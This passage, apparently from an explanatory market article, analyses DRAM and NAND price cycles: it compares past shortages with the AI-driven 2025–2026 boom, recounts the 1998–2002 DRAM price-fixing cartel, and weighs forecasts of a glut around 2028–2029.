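The boom ended in late 2018. Makers had added capacity and moved to denser processes, while cloud companies slowed their purchases and other customers used up their inventories. DRAM sales fell 37.1% in 2019, according to Silicon Almanac's *The memory cycle*. Micron's shares had already fallen 56% between May and December 2018, while its reported profits were still near their peak. Its operating profit fell 80%, to $3 billion in fiscal 2020, but it did not make an annual loss.

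### Four shortages side by side

| | Early to mid-1990s | 2017–2018 | 2020–2023 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | DRAM | DRAM and NAND | cheap car and power chips | DRAM and NAND |
| Source of demand | Windows PCs | servers and phones | electronics for the home, then cars | AI data centers |
| Number of suppliers | about 20 for DRAM | 3 main ones for DRAM | several, depending on the chip | 3 main ones for DRAM, plus CXMT |
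| Price rise | sharp in 1993–94 | about 90% for DRAM | up to about 20% at TSMC | about 300% for conventional DRAM in a year |
| Time for new supply | about 2 years | about 2 years | 2 years or more | about 1 year in a bought building, 4 on a new site |
| Ending | glut and price collapse | glut, with sales down 37% | gradual recovery | not over for DRAM |

The "about 2 years" for the 1990s is the time between the shortage and the glut. For 2017–2018, it is the time Samsung took to build its first production line at Pyeongtaek, from groundbreaking in May 2015 to mass production in 2017. Micron's first new fab in Idaho will have taken nearly five years, partly because of the slump.

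Memory makers used to get much more additional output from existing fabs. According to Patel and colleagues, the amount of data that fits in a given area of DRAM grew about a hundredfold per decade when progress was fastest, but only doubled in the past decade. Supply therefore depends more on new fabs than it did in the 1990s. This is a good reason to expect this shortage to last longer than earlier ones, but a glut could still follow once the new fabs are ready.

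Past booms lasted four to seven quarters, according to UncoverAlpha. The price of the benchmark DDR4 chip has been rising since about April 2025, nearly seven quarters, so the current boom is already about as long as the longest of those.

### The argument from the 1990s

Bank of America made the best-known comparison with the 1990s when it called 2026 a "supercycle similar to the boom of the 1990s", a phrase SK hynix repeated in its market outlook. The bank's forecast that DRAM revenue would grow by 51% in 2026 was much too low. Revenue in the third quarter was more than four and a half times that of a year earlier.

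HSBC made the argument in more detail in March 2026, in a report that recommended buying SK hynix shares. The bank said the market was at the midpoint of a boom like that of 1990–1995, with AI driving demand as office computers had then. It also pointed out that the earlier boom lasted even though makers were expanding quickly and competing hard. In 1992 there were at least 15 DRAM makers, and the three largest had only 36% of the market. By this reasoning, a boom with three dominant makers should also be able to last that long.

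The dates of these booms are uncertain. HSBC counts the current one from the first half of 2024, so if March 2026 was the midpoint, the boom would end around early 2028. If it lasted six years, as HSBC says the 1990s shortage did, it would end around early 2030. But Patel and colleagues date the earlier boom from 1993, so by their count it lasted only about three years. HSBC counts years of growing revenue, and for most of the early 1990s revenue could grow without a severe shortage.

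The two booms are more alike in demand than in price. Both began when a new kind of computing needed far more memory. In the earlier boom, revenue grew sixfold over five years, mostly because chipmakers sold more chips, and buyers had time to adjust. In the 2026 shortage, prices quadrupled in about a year, which gives customers a much stronger reason to find ways of using less memory. If the current boom follows the earlier one to the end, it will end in a crash.

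### Price fixing from 1998 to 2002

Buyers have some reason to be suspicious when DRAM makers do well. Between 1998 and 2002, several makers secretly coordinated the prices they charged large computer companies. Four of them pleaded guilty in the United States:

| Company | Year of plea agreement | US fine |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon | 2004 | $160 million |
| Hynix, now SK hynix | 2005 | $185 million |
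| Samsung | 2005 | $300 million |
| Elpida | 2006 | $84 million |

Several executives went to prison. Micron had taken part but escaped prosecution by cooperating with investigators. In 2010, the European Commission fined nine companies a total of €331 million over the same cartel, and again spared Micron because the company had reported it.

All three of today's main DRAM makers were involved in the cartel. Their secret contacts did not prevent a glut, and DRAM prices collapsed in 2001, midway through the cartel period. The cartel influenced prices in particular deals but could not stop its members from having too much capacity.

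American buyers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron again after the 2017–2018 boom, accusing them of colluding to limit supply. In 2022, a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of one of these cases because the companies' similar behavior could have had other explanations. Any case about the 2026 shortage would probably face the same difficulty, because high prices or slow construction at all three companies would not be enough without evidence of an agreement.

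### The case that the cycle is over

Few people claim that memory prices will never fall. UncoverAlpha, whose author owns shares in SK hynix and Samsung, expects a correction in which revenue falls 15–25%, compared with 25–40% in past slumps. Kwak Noh-jung, SK hynix's chief executive, said in August that demand might soften or level off after 2030 but would not collapse, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of* (2026). In *Micron's memory boom*, Vellante (2026) thinks the market could be going through a lasting change and an ordinary boom at the same time.

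The DRAM market was already down to three main makers in 2016, yet it slumped in 2019 and 2023. With so few companies, each knows that building too much will hurt its own prices, but UncoverAlpha admits that people expected this to restrain production in 2016 too. The three makers' combined share of DRAM sales has also fallen, from 94% in 2021 to 87% in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in Silicon Almanac, mainly because CXMT has grown.

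Long-term supply agreements are the best evidence for a real change. In November 2025, Dan Hutcheson wrote in TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* that he would be surprised if they returned, but they returned within months. Fortune (2026) reports that customers who walk away from Micron's five-year contracts lose the money they have put down.

However, the contracts protect only part of Micron's sales. The first 16 guarantee about $100 billion in revenue, according to Think Insights' *Micron's Windfall, Not A Moat*. Over five years, that is $20 billion a year, which is 15% of Micron's revenue in fiscal 2026 but more than half of its revenue in fiscal 2025. The contracts could therefore keep Micron out of serious trouble, but sales could still fall steeply. Micron has since signed ten more, which should raise the guaranteed amount.

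Customers may also try to renegotiate their contracts. During the pandemic shortage, many companies signed long-term agreements with the contract chipmaker GlobalFoundries. When they had too many chips in 2023, some paid fees for unused capacity, and others got more time to take their orders. Memory makers may be reluctant to sue cloud companies they hope to sell to for decades.

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have far more money than the PC makers of the 1990s, but they are spending a growing share of it. HSBC puts their capital spending at about 87% of the cash from their operations in 2026, up from 64% in 2025 and 43% in 2018. They cannot raise that share much further without borrowing.

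Kwak argues that a maker is unlikely to overproduce memory it designs for a particular customer. This may be true of HBM, but TrendForce expected HBM to be only 9% of DRAM bits at the end of 2026. HBM could also make a glut of conventional DRAM worse. If HBM demand fell by half and makers moved those wafers to conventional DRAM, the supply of conventional DRAM would rise by about 14%, because a wafer yields many more bits of conventional DRAM than of HBM.

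UncoverAlpha compares AI with energy because people use more of both when they get cheaper. A household does not buy a second phone because DRAM is cheap, but a company might run more AI agents. This could well support memory demand over several years, but it would not necessarily help much in the first year of a glut, because a cloud company also needs accelerators, buildings and electricity before it can use more memory. PC buyers also got more memory for their money after 1995, yet Micron's revenue still fell by nearly half.

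### Why new fabs tend to arrive together

Economists described this kind of cycle long before memory chips existed. Silicon Almanac traces the idea to a 1926 US government study of pig farming. When pork is expensive, farmers raise more pigs. The pigs all reach the market later, the price falls, and farmers cut back until pork is expensive again.

In 1938, the economist Mordecai Ezekiel worked out that such swings shrink over time if farmers respond to a change in price less strongly than buyers do, and grow if farmers respond more strongly. For example, if supply responds 0.88 times as strongly as demand, a price 30% above normal leads to one about 26% below normal, and then to one about 23% above.

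Memory is especially prone to price swings because buyers respond little to price in the short run, while makers respond to high prices with very large investments. The time needed to build a fab also contributes. In Silicon Almanac's simplified model of the industry, prices settle close to the cost of production if makers can add capacity at once. If a fab takes two years to build, prices still swing between 0.77 and 1.31 times that cost after many years.

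Even a chipmaker that forecasts the market correctly can build too late. In September 2022, SK hynix said it would build its M15X fab for an upturn it expected in 2025. It planned to start work that October, but the market slumped and the company put off construction until 2024, so the cleanroom opened only after the shortage had started.

New supply is again likely to arrive in a short period, because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all have new fabs due to start production in 2027 or 2028. These fabs are far fewer than the 50 or so announced in 1995 and 1996, but each is much larger.

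### A few buyers and the size of the next slump

The 2026 boom depends on fewer customers than any of the earlier ones. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that servers now account for 60–70% of memory demand, up from about 30% before the AI boom (Fortune, 2026). Nine cloud companies were on course to buy 40–50% of the world's memory by value. In the 1990s, a memory maker's sales ultimately depended on millions of households and offices, which were unlikely to change their plans all at once.

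Cloud companies helped end the 2018 boom by slowing their memory purchases. They were a smaller part of the market then, and their budgets did not have to cover memory at four times the old price.

Several forecasters think the next glut could come at the end of the decade. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that a rally in memory shares had stalled because investors feared oversupply. The Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, quoted in Blocks and Files' *Memory semiconductor supercycle set to run through 2028*, considers a glut in 2028–2029 a realistic possibility if AI demand slows. Sigmaintell thinks a pullback is possible in 2029, according to Chiang. Counterpoint Research gives no date but argues that memory is still a commodity and that competition will push prices down once the new capacity is running.

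UncoverAlpha's mild slump would require prices to stay high. If makers shipped 20% more bits and revenue fell by 25%, the average price would fall by 37.5%, which would leave conventional DRAM at about two and a half times its late-2025 price. In 1996, the first year of an earlier slump, the price fell by 51%.

Memory prices could fall much further than in past downturns without causing losses like those of 2023. Micron's operating costs were only about 19% of its revenue between June and August 2026, so if its cost per bit stayed the same, its average price could fall by about 80% before it made an operating loss. At the 2018 peak, a fall of about half would have caused one. New fabs will raise costs somewhat, but the makers could stay profitable through a severe price collapse, and the lower prices would be very good for phone and PC buyers.
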